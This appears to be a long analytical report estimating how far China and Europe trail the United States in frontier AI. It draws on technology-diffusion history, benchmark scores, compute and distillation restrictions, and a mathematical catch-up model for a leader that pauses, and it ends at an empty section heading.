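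In *World Technology Usage Lags*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito also calculated how many years earlier the United States had used each of ten technologies as intensively as 185 countries did. These lags in use, rather than capability, were often as long as a country's lag in income per person. Fink and colleagues give the example of Vietnam, which in 1994 reached the level of personal computer use that the United States had in 1980.

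Mobile networks may be an exception to this pattern. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing countries use technologies at 53 percent of the intensity of advanced economies on average, but at 98 percent for 3G and 135 percent for 4G. They see this as evidence that developing countries skipped fixed telephone lines and went straight to mobile. But they measure use of these networks by counting the people who live within reach of a signal, whether or not they own a phone, so the figures are better evidence that the networks are available than that people use them intensively.

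The equivalent mistake for AI would be to compare countries by how many people have access to a chatbot. Most countries would look similar by that measure, but they could differ much more in how much work their firms do with AI.

### Whether latecomers can copy their way to the front

The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that starting late has advantages. A latecomer can borrow technology that others spent decades developing and build modern factories from the start, so once it begins to industrialise it can grow faster than the pioneers did. But he thought latecomers needed institutions to make up for what they lacked, such as the large banks that financed German industry and the state, which played much the same role in Russia.

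Japan fits his argument well. It adopted steamships 88 years after the United States, but it closed most of the gap after the Meiji Restoration of the 1860s, when a new government set out to industrialise, and its lag for electricity was only five years. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore caught up in a similar way a century later. They often trailed even sub-Saharan Africa in adopting technologies invented before 1950, but they adopted newer ones about as fast as the rich countries did.

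But backwardness alone can't be enough, or sub-Saharan Africa would also have caught up. Latin America even lost ground, adopting technologies invented before 1950 sooner than the average country but most later ones more slowly.

Weapons may be harder to copy than consumer goods. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that imitation stopped saving time and money as weapons became more complex. Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to HMS Dreadnought, the British ship that had made older battleships obsolete. In 2019, more than a century later, China was struggling to match American jet fighters despite access to foreign designs through espionage.

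Their explanation is that a modern weapon has many parts that must all work together almost perfectly. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they point out that an engine with a 0.1 percent chance of failure would be unacceptable in a single-engine fighter such as the American F-35. They thought China trailed in engines, aerospace software and stealth, and that even its older J-15 fighter had engine problems. Much of the knowledge needed to fix such problems is tacit, meaning engineers acquire it through practice and can't fully write it down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli cite former US Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter and his co-authors, who wrote that such knowledge is very hard to steal.

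Complexity may not fully explain China's slow progress in fighters. In The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019), Robert Farley replied that export controls and intellectual property law also keep countries such as China from obtaining what they need, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. This matters for forecasts because governments can change export rules quickly but can't make an engine simpler. If controls caused much of the delay, China's experience shows how well they can hold a rival back, and is weaker evidence that the technology is hard to copy.

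An article in China-US Focus also defends copying in military affairs. It argues that China can produce new hardware faster and more cheaply by imitating American designs than by inventing its own, and might eventually surpass the United States. But it describes backwardness as an opportunity that a country can fail to use, rather than an inherent advantage. This is close to Gerschenkron's position. Gilli and Gilli disagree with that position mainly about how often the opportunity still exists.

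A state that can obtain a weapon may still be unable to use it well. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argued that a military innovation spreads more slowly the more money it costs and the more an organisation has to change to use it. Aircraft carriers require a lot of money and organisational change, and few navies have ever operated them effectively. Suicide bombing costs very little, but Horowitz found that older militant groups with established methods often didn't adopt it, while newer groups did.

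AI models are easier to copy than fighter engines in one important way. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, needs only suitable chips to run the model, whereas someone who steals an engine design still has to build the engine. Gilli and Gilli's argument applies better to the chips, where Arbel and Tokson also thought leads could last. Horowitz's argument applies once an army or company has an excellent model, because it still has to reorganise its work around the model.

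### Wide use as a source of national power

General-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, improve over time and have uses across the whole economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that they make a country powerful when many of its industries use them well, which takes decades, and that it matters much less who invented them or led the newest industry. He disputes the assumption, made in most arguments about an AI race, that the country with the best models gains the most power.

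Ding's case from the late nineteenth century shows that a country can lead in a major new industry without becoming the leading economy. Germany led the world in the chemical industry and had some of the best scientists, but it was the United States that overtook Britain as the leading economy. He attributes this to machine tools, which American manufacturers used in one industry after another. The United States had weaker top scientists, but it trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who could put the tools to work. Similarly, Japan led in parts of electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected it to overtake the United States, but American firms spread computing more widely through the economy.

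Ding's argument implies that China could build the best AI model in the world and still gain less from AI than the United States, if American hospitals, factories and offices used it more. He thinks China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so forecasts based on its research output exaggerate its future power. On this view, the United States should train many more people to apply AI, instead of concentrating only on keeping its newest models ahead.

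Ding's argument could also favor China. If Chan is right that Chinese policymakers want AI mainly as a general-purpose technology for industry and services, they are already pursuing the wide adoption that Ding considers decisive. Whether they succeed would then matter more than a gap of a few months between the two countries' best models.

Ding's theory has limits as a guide to AI. It rests mainly on three industrial revolutions. In each, the new technology took decades to change the economy, so countries had time to train engineers and reorganise factories. If AI could do much of that work itself, it might spread much faster than machine tools did. The theory would also fail if a lead in AI capability gave one country a decisive strategic advantage before most of its economy had adopted AI.

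### Months or decades

Suppose an American company releases a new kind of AI system in January 2027. If its rivals learn about it as fast as the firms in Mansfield's study did, they will know in detail how it works by about January 2028. If Chinese companies enter the market as fast as the competitors in Agarwal and Gort's latest period, their versions will appear in mid-2030. If other countries trail the United States by as much as they did with personal computers, the average country will start using such systems six years after the United States does. A 14-year lag, like Vietnam's in computer use, would delay equal use until 2041. For many older technologies, poorer countries have never matched how intensively rich ones use them.

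In at least one case, AI has spread faster than the shorter of these precedents. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by about four months, roughly a tenth of the 3.4 years in Agarwal and Gort's data. One case doesn't establish a typical lag, and R1 was not necessarily equal to the best American model of the time. But it suggests that a competing Chinese system is unlikely to take several years unless something other than a lack of knowledge holds Chinese firms back.

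The lags of decades are relevant to a different forecast, which is when China's economy will get as much out of AI as America's. The best evidence for that forecast is on intensity of use, where even countries that adopted a technology early could stay behind for a very long time. The 45-year average lag is a poor precedent for either forecast, because it includes steamships and railways, and because the leading countries also needed much of that time.

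A government can use AI on its own population before the rest of the economy adopts it. A security ministry can buy a system, connect it to cameras or phone records and train a few hundred staff while most of the country's factories and hospitals have barely changed. The obstacles Horowitz describes still apply inside the ministry, since police forces can be slow to change how they work. But anyone who used Comin and Mestieri's evidence on whole economies to predict how long such a ministry needs would greatly overestimate the time.

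## How far trailing countries are behind in AI today

With older technologies, trailing countries took anywhere from months to decades to catch up. For AI, analysts now have more than three years of test scores to measure the gap, and most of their estimates put the best Chinese models three to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ partly because analysts use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has matched another. In November 2026, reports began to appear that American restrictions were slowing Chinese developers, which could lengthen the lag.

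### From test scores to months

The research organisation Epoch AI rates both countries' models on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into a single score. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Since September 2024, the best score in the world has risen by about 14 points a year.

To find China's lag on a given day, Epoch AI counts back to the last day on which the best American model was no better than China's current best. It treats two models as equally good if their scores are within one point of each other. The scores below are enough to work out China's lag in July 2026.

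| Model | Country | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | United States | 11 December 2025 | 155.07 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | United States | 5 February 2026 | 156.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | United States | 5 March 2026 | 158.55 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | United States | 23 April 2026 | 161.71 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | China | 19 May 2026 | 153.55 |
| Claude Fable 5 | United States | 9 June 2026 | 162.48 |
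| Kimi K3 | China | 16 July 2026 | 157.33 |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.33, so under the one-point rule an American model had to score above 158.33 to count as better. GPT-5.3 Codex, the best American model in February, scored below that, but GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March, scored above it. Kimi K3 came out 133 days after GPT-5.4 Pro, so China was 4.4 months behind that day.

The capability gap gives the same answer. Kimi K3 was 5.15 points behind Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so that gap equals 4.4 months of progress.

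On 15 July, the day before Kimi K3 came out, the lag was much longer, at 7.1 months. China's best model was then Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, which the United States had passed on 11 December with GPT-5.2 Pro. After Kimi K3's release, the lag began to grow again by a day each day, and by 13 August it was 5.3 months. Measurements taken on the day of a big Chinese release will therefore show the lag at its shortest.

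The scores are uncertain. Epoch's 90 percent interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. Even if every American score were exactly right, Kimi K3's lag would have been 5.3 months at the bottom of that interval and 2.8 months at the top.

### The main estimates

Epoch AI calculated how far Chinese models lagged behind the frontier on every day from 2023 to the end of 2025. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag was behind GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, 14 months after its release. American companies built every model at the frontier in those years.

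In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model was an average of four months behind closed models from January to May 2026. Epoch used a generous rule for this estimate. It recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the test results and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it won in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag rose to six months.

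The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek itself conceded a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

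Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, published in November 2026, gives the longest recent figure, nine months. The figure is a prediction about the effect of export controls and obstacles to distillation, and the article cites no test or analyst for it. The article also reports a September estimate by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

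| Source of estimate | Models compared | Period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 under a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models | Spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | Its own V4 and leading American models | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
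| Mozilla | Open-weight models and the frontier | September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| Tom's Hardware | Chinese and Western models | Expected after November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

### Doubts about CAISI's eight months

CAISI tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in cybersecurity, software development, mathematics, natural sciences and abstract reasoning. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, both then less than three months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, released in August 2025, and thought it nearly matched the best American models only in mathematics. It also concluded that the gap between the United States and China was widening. The Decoder was sceptical, partly because CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the result, and partly because an independent index showed a steady gap.

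Epoch AI's ECI score for V4 Pro supports CAISI's assessment of the model. V4 Pro scores 149.24, just below GPT-5's 150, and GPT-5 was eight and a half months old when V4 Pro came out.

This model's lag is weaker evidence of how far behind the whole country is. Under Epoch's one-point rule, V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, which remained the best American model until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro that October. Counting from that release gives a lag of 6.5 months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot had released four days before V4 Pro, also scored higher on the ECI, at 151. Its lag on the day V4 Pro came out was 5.2 months.

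The same set of scores can therefore put China 8.5, 6.5 or 5.2 months behind in the same week. CAISI considered V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model, and the two scores are uncertain enough that CAISI could be right. But its eight-month estimate is for one developer's model, and a country's lag depends on the best model any of its developers has.

### Why the estimates disagree

Percentages cause the most confusion, with published figures for the gap between American and Chinese AI ranging from 2.7 to 28 percent. The 2.7 percent figure, in Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, comes from Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, notes that this gap was 17 percent in 2023 and sees the fall as a weakening of American leadership. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent, down from 10 to 15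 percent over the previous year, according to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). A month later, Tom's Hardware reported that the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28 percent.

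These percentages come from different scales, so they aren't directly comparable. Kimi K3 scored 3.2 percent below Claude Fable 5 on the ECI but was 4.4 months behind it. If Epoch added 100 points to every model's score, the gap in scores would shrink to 2 percent, but the lag would still be 4.4 months.

On tests with a maximum score, the gap can also close because strong models are already near the maximum and have little room to improve. Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development* reports that the American lead on MMLU, a test of language understanding, fell from 17.5 percent at the end of 2023 to 0.3 percent in 2024. On MMMU, a test of general reasoning, it fell only from 13.5 to 8.1 percent over the same period. China's lag has also fallen since its peak of 14 months in 2024, but it has not come close to zero. Qian observes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*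 that commentators keep describing China as catching up or winning, while evaluations consistently show it months behind.

The measured gap also depends on the tests used, because developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks, whose questions or formats they know in advance, but not on private ones. Epoch AI cites evidence that open-weight models do worse on private tests than closed models do, so its estimates of the gap may be too short. V4 Pro also did worse in CAISI's private testing than in DeepSeek's technical report.

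For each benchmark, *How far behind are open models?* counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach each 5 percent step in the score. It argues that the gap is probably larger on real work than on private tests, because large closed laboratories have more varied data and learn from more business customers. This argument is plausible, but it rests on likely causes rather than a measurement of real work.

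Artificial Analysis recently revised its index, adding a test of how often models make things up. Chinese models did relatively badly on that test, so the revision may explain part of the 18-point gap in November.

Many analysts estimate China's lag from that of open-weight models, since Chinese companies have released the weights of nearly all their leading models. This method is becoming less reliable because Qwen 4, a recent flagship from Alibaba, is closed, and American firms such as Thinking Machines Lab now release open-weight models. A measure that leaves out closed Chinese models will overstate China's lag whenever one of them is the country's best.

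None of these measurements includes models that companies have not released. The newsletter ChinaTalk, in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, adds two months to the American lead, a figure based on the writer's own judgment, because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for months while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Carlos Perez, a security specialist interviewed by The Cipher Brief, says China also operates models that are not public, so the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

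### Europe

Europe is much further behind than China if it has to rely on its own companies. In April 2026, the French company Mistral released Mistral Medium 3.5, which Epoch AI scores at 142.5. OpenAI's o1 had reached that level 16 months earlier. Under the one-point rule, the lag is about 13 months, because the American frontier did not move clearly past o1 until Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. An estimate of 6 to 12 months for Europe would be too optimistic for Mistral.

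How far Europe trails depends heavily on whether Google DeepMind counts as European, since it has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. Epoch AI lists it under both the United States and the United Kingdom in one dataset and under the United States alone in another. By the first listing, Britain shared the lead with the United States in November 2025, when DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro had the highest ECI score in the world.

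### Chips and rented compute

Most explanations of China's lag start with compute. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a new flagship model and to run the experiments that come before it. Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips they want most, and since 2022 exporters have needed a US licence to ship its H100 chips to China. Chinese companies have got around the controls by smuggling chips and renting computers in other countries.

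The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, has made the best available estimate of how much compute adds to a country's lead in AI. According to ChinaTalk, IFP found that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. IFP used the past relationship between compute and capability to calculate that this advantage should put the United States about 13 months ahead.

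Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if every doubling has the same effect, each is worth a little over three months. On that assumption, a Chinese company that lost half its compute would fall about three months further behind. The calculation leaves out differences in how well companies use their chips. Some people think scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient, and DeepSeek is known for getting more out of fewer chips. ChinaTalk questions this, because companies with more compute can run more experiments and so should find more improvements.

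A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power abroad. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which carries a Reuters investigation, reports that the rule covers foreign data centres that provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 750 H100 chips. Companies already selling such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

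Moonshot is especially exposed because it prefers to rent compute abroad. One person familiar with the company told Reuters that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute. The same person thought the next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly abandoned a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia and begun looking for compute in Europe.

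These are predictions by anonymous sources about a rule that was only days old, so they are weak evidence of its effect. The rule also can't explain every delay. Zhipu, also called Z.ai, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, which one of Reuters' sources attributed partly to safeguards against distillation. The source expected the new rule to delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

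The effect on China as a whole will depend on the companies that need foreign compute least. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

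Huawei's individual chips are still far behind Nvidia's. Its forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin R200 can do 50 quadrillion when running models, according to Tom's Hardware. The Ascend can move 4 terabytes a second to and from its memory, against about 20 for the Rubin. The gap is smaller in the links between chips, which carry 2 terabytes a second for the Ascend and 2.6 for the Rubin. These links matter because a training run spreads its work over many chips, which sit idle while they wait for data. Huawei seems to be improving fastest in these links, since an earlier comparison by Epoch AI found that the custom network in its CloudMatrix system had less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's.

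### Distillation

A developer that distils a stronger model can target particular skills by choosing which prompts to send it (Center for a New American Security, 2026). Many companies distil models legitimately. The German company Black Forest Labs distilled its own image model into smaller versions, and OpenAI sells tools that let customers distil its models. The dispute is about companies that distil models without permission and on a huge scale.

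American accusations grew during 2026. In April a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu and other Chinese developers, up from the 16 million it had reported in February. The increase may partly reflect better detection. Anthropic attributed 151 million of these exchanges to Alibaba, whose prompts focused on software engineering and long tasks. OpenAI has accused people associated with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning.

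Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told China's National Business Daily in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that month that distillation was a standard technique, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. They said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

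The denial and the accusations are partly about different things, since a company could have distilled American models and still owe most of its progress to a better architecture. One of Reuters' sources said Moonshot had begun distilling models from Google and Meta after Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If true, this shows that Moonshot distils, but not how much it gains from doing so. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents shows that distillation is widespread, though much of it is used to build small models for industry rather than models that compete with the best ones.

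Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) objects to the word "theft" because distillers use the same public interface as any other customer and don't obtain the original model's weights, training data or design. It also quotes the White House memo's admission that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". This is a fair point about what distillers obtain, but it doesn't settle whether they broke the terms of access or how much they gained.

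IFP estimates that China's shortage of compute should put it 13 months behind, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the lag that Epoch AI measured, but the match is weak support for the estimate. IFP had little evidence to calibrate it, mainly experiments that DeepSeek published with R1. Also, if compute and distillation explain the whole lag, China would have gained no time from published research, staff or spying.

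American companies have made distillation harder by hiding their models' step-by-step reasoning, which is valuable training material, and by trying to detect suspicious prompts. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI reports that its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 percent to under 1 percent. Neither figure measures how much capability Chinese models have lost as a result.

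ChinaTalk gives several reasons to expect that the safeguards won't fully prevent distillation. A grey market in China resells access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, some of which also sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. In programming, a customer has to see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, so a distiller can copy those steps and check the code without seeing the reasoning.

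Chan told VOA that safeguards against distillation are likely to have an effect sooner than limits on rented compute, because developers use other models' outputs in post-training, the stage that refines an existing model. Limits on rented compute would do more damage to pretraining, which builds a new model's basic abilities. Consistent with this, Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in late November, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the much larger GLM-5.5 remained unfinished.

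### Stolen weights

A company that stole the weights of a leading model could match that model at once if it had enough chips to run it, but the theft would not give it the next model. American limits on chips therefore make stolen weights less useful. Safeguards against distillation do not prevent the theft of weights.

There is no good public estimate of how much China has gained through espionage. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, list it among the ways Chinese developers benefit from the United States, but don't estimate how much they gain. If a company had stolen the best American model and released it as its own, China's lag on the ECI would have dropped to almost nothing, which has never happened. This is only weak evidence against theft, because a government that stole a model for its own use would have good reason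 to keep it secret.

### Published research and open weights

Developers also learn from papers, from each other's released models and from knowing that a method worked. DeepSeek's R1, released four months after OpenAI's preview of o1, is the usual example. Epoch AI doubts that such learning can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Even a company that understood a rival's new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the rival would keep advancing in the meantime. Chinese companies such as MiniMax and Zhipu still use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could copy what worked.

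Some of this knowledge is for sale. Leading laboratories pay high prices for new datasets and for practice environments, in which a model learns by attempting tasks and getting a score. ChinaTalk says suppliers often sell the same material to others months later for far less, so a company that waits can get similar results on a smaller budget.

Knowledge also flows to the United States. Cursor, an American company that makes programming tools, built its own model on top of a Chinese open-weight one. Countries with no leading developer gain the most from open weights, because their companies can download a model four to six months behind the frontier. A French company that did so in the summer of 2026 would have had a much better model than any Mistral had built.

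The 2026 restrictions do little about this channel. Export rules can limit how many chips a company uses to run a downloaded model, but not what its engineers learn from a paper. Developers' decisions matter more, and American companies already do not release the weights of their best models.

### Staff

Engineers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed. There is little evidence of how much this contributes to Chinese models. tilmanr and Schaeffer list returning staff among China's gains from the United States but do not estimate the size of the effect.

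The available numbers cover where researchers trained. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and a growing share of them stay there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. This enlarges China's talent pool, but researchers who never leave can't bring home experience from American laboratories. The chip rules and the safeguards against distillation don't stop anyone from changing employers, though fewer chips could make jobs in China less attractive to researchers who want to train very large models.

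## Turning a measured lag into a catch-up forecast

If the best Chinese models are six months behind the best American ones, China would reach today's American level in six months at its current speed. But part of that speed comes from copying the United States, and China has less to copy as it gets closer to the frontier. A forecaster therefore needs to know how much of China's progress depends on the American lead, which no benchmark measures.

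Gan's model converts a lag into a catch-up time for any answer to this question. Readers can check the basic version by hand, which is useful because Gan had an AI system derive and check the algebra before reviewing its output.

### Why the last few points take longest

Each month in the model, a trailing state gains a fixed number of points (a) from its own research and closes a fixed share (δ) of its gap with the leader (G) through diffusion. Its speed is therefore a + δG points a month.

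For Belmar, the invented country 12 points behind Arden, a = 0.5 and δ = 0.125. The table shows what happens to Belmar after Arden halts.

| Months after Arden halts | Gap in points | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 11.1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Belmar closes the first half of the gap in less than four months and needs more than seven for the second half. Gan's formula for the whole catch-up time is:

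T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + u), where u = δG₀/a

Here G₀ is the gap on the day the leader halts, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research on that day. For Belmar, u is 1.5 divided by 0.5, or 3.

The formula works because the sum of the gap and a/δ shrinks at a constant percentage rate. For Belmar, a/δ is 4 points, so the sum starts at 16 and has to fall to 4 for the gap to close. It shrinks at a rate of an eighth a month, so falling to a quarter takes 8 × ln 4 months, or 11.1.

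At its initial speed of 2 points a month, Belmar would have covered the 12 points in six months. This is also its calendar lag, provided both countries have been advancing at the same steady pace. Dividing the catch-up time by the lag gives:

T*/lag = (1 + u) ln(1 + u)/u

The ratio is 1.85 for Belmar. It is close to 1 for a country that copies almost nothing, and it has no upper limit. Because the ratio depends only on u, a forecaster can multiply a measured lag by it. The table does this for the range of lags that most analysts find for China.

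| Share of current progress that comes from diffusion | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 50 percent | 5.5 | 8.3 | 11.1 |
| 80 percent | 8.0 | 12.1 | 16.1 |
| 90 percent | 10.2 | 15.4 | 20.5 |

Catch-up could therefore take from four months to well over a year and a half, and the estimate depends about as much on the diffusion share as on the lag. A government that treats the lag as a deadline may think it has half as much time as it does.

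### Where the estimate of a year comes from

Gan has no direct measurement of the diffusion share and instead calculates it from a lag and a catch-up time. If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the catch-up time is twice the lag, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies 3.9/4.9, or 80 percent, of the trailing state's progress. With the same catch-up time and a lag of four months, u has to be 15.8 and the share rises to 94 percent. With a lag of eight months, u is 1.4 and the share falls to 58 percent.

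Both starting figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 for slowing American AI development. The forecasters put the American lead at about 4 to 8 months and estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted. They explain that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. That is a good reason to expect catching up to take longer than the current lag, but they show no calculation for why it would take a year rather than nine or 18 months. They spent less than a week on the proposals and call them tentative.

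The estimate also supports their argument that the United States should slow down even if China doesn't. They say the United States could speed up again if China came close to overtaking it. The longer China needs to catch up, the safer that plan is. They think the plan gains "at most a year or so".

Citing Gan's model as evidence that China needs 12 months would therefore be circular, since the model assumes the 12 months and uses it to calculate the 80 percent. A lag alone can't determine both numbers, because a trailing state could keep pace through weak research and a lot of copying, or through strong research and very little copying.

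An August 2026 newsletter article, *America First*, points out that American arguments about China often conflict. Many people say that China will overtake the United States if American companies slow down, and some of them also say that Chinese models are mostly copies. If the models were only copies, an American slowdown would slow both countries and no treaty would be necessary. The article admits that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. In Gan's equation, both claims can be partly true, because a halt by the leader slows the trailing state without stopping its own research.

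The missing measurement requires a period when one source of progress changed and the other didn't. If American companies made distillation much harder while Chinese compute stayed the same, the resulting slowdown in Chinese progress would indicate how much distillation had contributed. The restrictions of late 2026 are a poor test because they target distillation and rented compute at about the same time.

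### If the leader slows down instead of halting

A leader that keeps moving at a reduced speed, ν, will keep its lead as long as ν is at least as high as the trailing state's own research speed, a. The gap then settles at:

G* = (ν − a)/δ

If Arden halves its speed to 1 point a month, Belmar gains on it at first, but the gap settles at 4 points and Belmar never draws level. Arden's position is still weaker than before, because if it later had to halt, Belmar would catch up in 5.5 months instead of 11.

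If Arden slows to a quarter of a point a month, which is less than Belmar gains from its own research, Belmar overtakes it after just under 16 months.

In Gan's full model, the leader normally puts half of its compute into research on stronger models, and could cut that to about 0.86 percent without ever losing the lead. The cut can be this large because Gan assumes that the trailing state's own research is very weak. A leader that cut that far would also have almost no margin left if it had to stop.

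A leader that is overtaken can still finish first. In one of Gan's simulations, the leader pauses for 36 months while the trailing state keeps going and passes it. The trailing state then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level. The leader restarts and reaches the end of the scale first, in month 39.6. Its time in second place could still matter a great deal if the other state used its temporary lead to do something the leader couldn't reverse.

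### More compute means a faster catch-up

The simple formula assumes that the trailing state's own research stays constant, although compute is growing quickly. Gan's full model drops this assumption. It uses a scale from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A leader at full speed goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months. Compute doubles every six months, but Gan assumes that doubling the speed of research takes four times as much compute, so compute growth alone doubles that speed only once a year. Better models speed up research by another factor of ten between 0 and 1.

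Fitting this version to the same six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time gives a δ of 10.6 percent a month and a diffusion share of 81 percent. The agreement with the simple formula suggests the arithmetic is right but adds no evidence about China. The model also starts at a point that nobody had reached when Gan wrote. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give median dates between 2027 and 2030 for the full automation of software engineering, which is roughly Gan's starting point. By then, the lag might be quite different from the one measured in 2026.

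Growing compute matters most in a mutual pause. If both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, the capability gap stays the same. The longer the trailing state waits before secretly restarting, the more compute it will have. Its catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

This would be a problem for inspectors. If they needed ten months to discover a secret programme, they would find one that started at the beginning of the pause before the other country caught up. If the programme started a year into the pause, the country would catch up more than a month before they found it.

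Gan also varies the strength of the trailing state's own research while keeping its lag at six months. A state with stronger research has relied less on diffusion to keep pace, so it would slow down less if diffusion weakened.

| Trailing state's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Diffusion share | Catch-up time at the start of a pause | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
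| 13 percent (baseline) | 81 percent | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 27 percent | 61 percent | 9.1 months | 5.9 | 3.6 |
| 42 percent | 41 percent | 7.6 months | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| 71 percent | None | 6.0 months | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 100 percent (equal compute) | None | 4.4 months | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The baseline research speed of 13 percent looks too low for China. Under Gan's assumption about returns to compute, that speed corresponds to having 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, or about 1/58. The Institute for Progress put the American advantage in compute at about 16 to 1. A country with 1/16 of the leader's compute would do research at a quarter of the leader's speed, which is close to the second row and would shorten the catch-up time from 12 months to a little over nine.

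This comparison is rough because the Institute for Progress counted all the compute of the top laboratories, which use much of it to serve customers. Chinese companies might also get less research out of each chip. But a forecaster who believes both the 16 to 1 ratio and the 12 months has to explain why Chinese research is so much less productive than its compute suggests.

### Whether restrictions can slow diffusion

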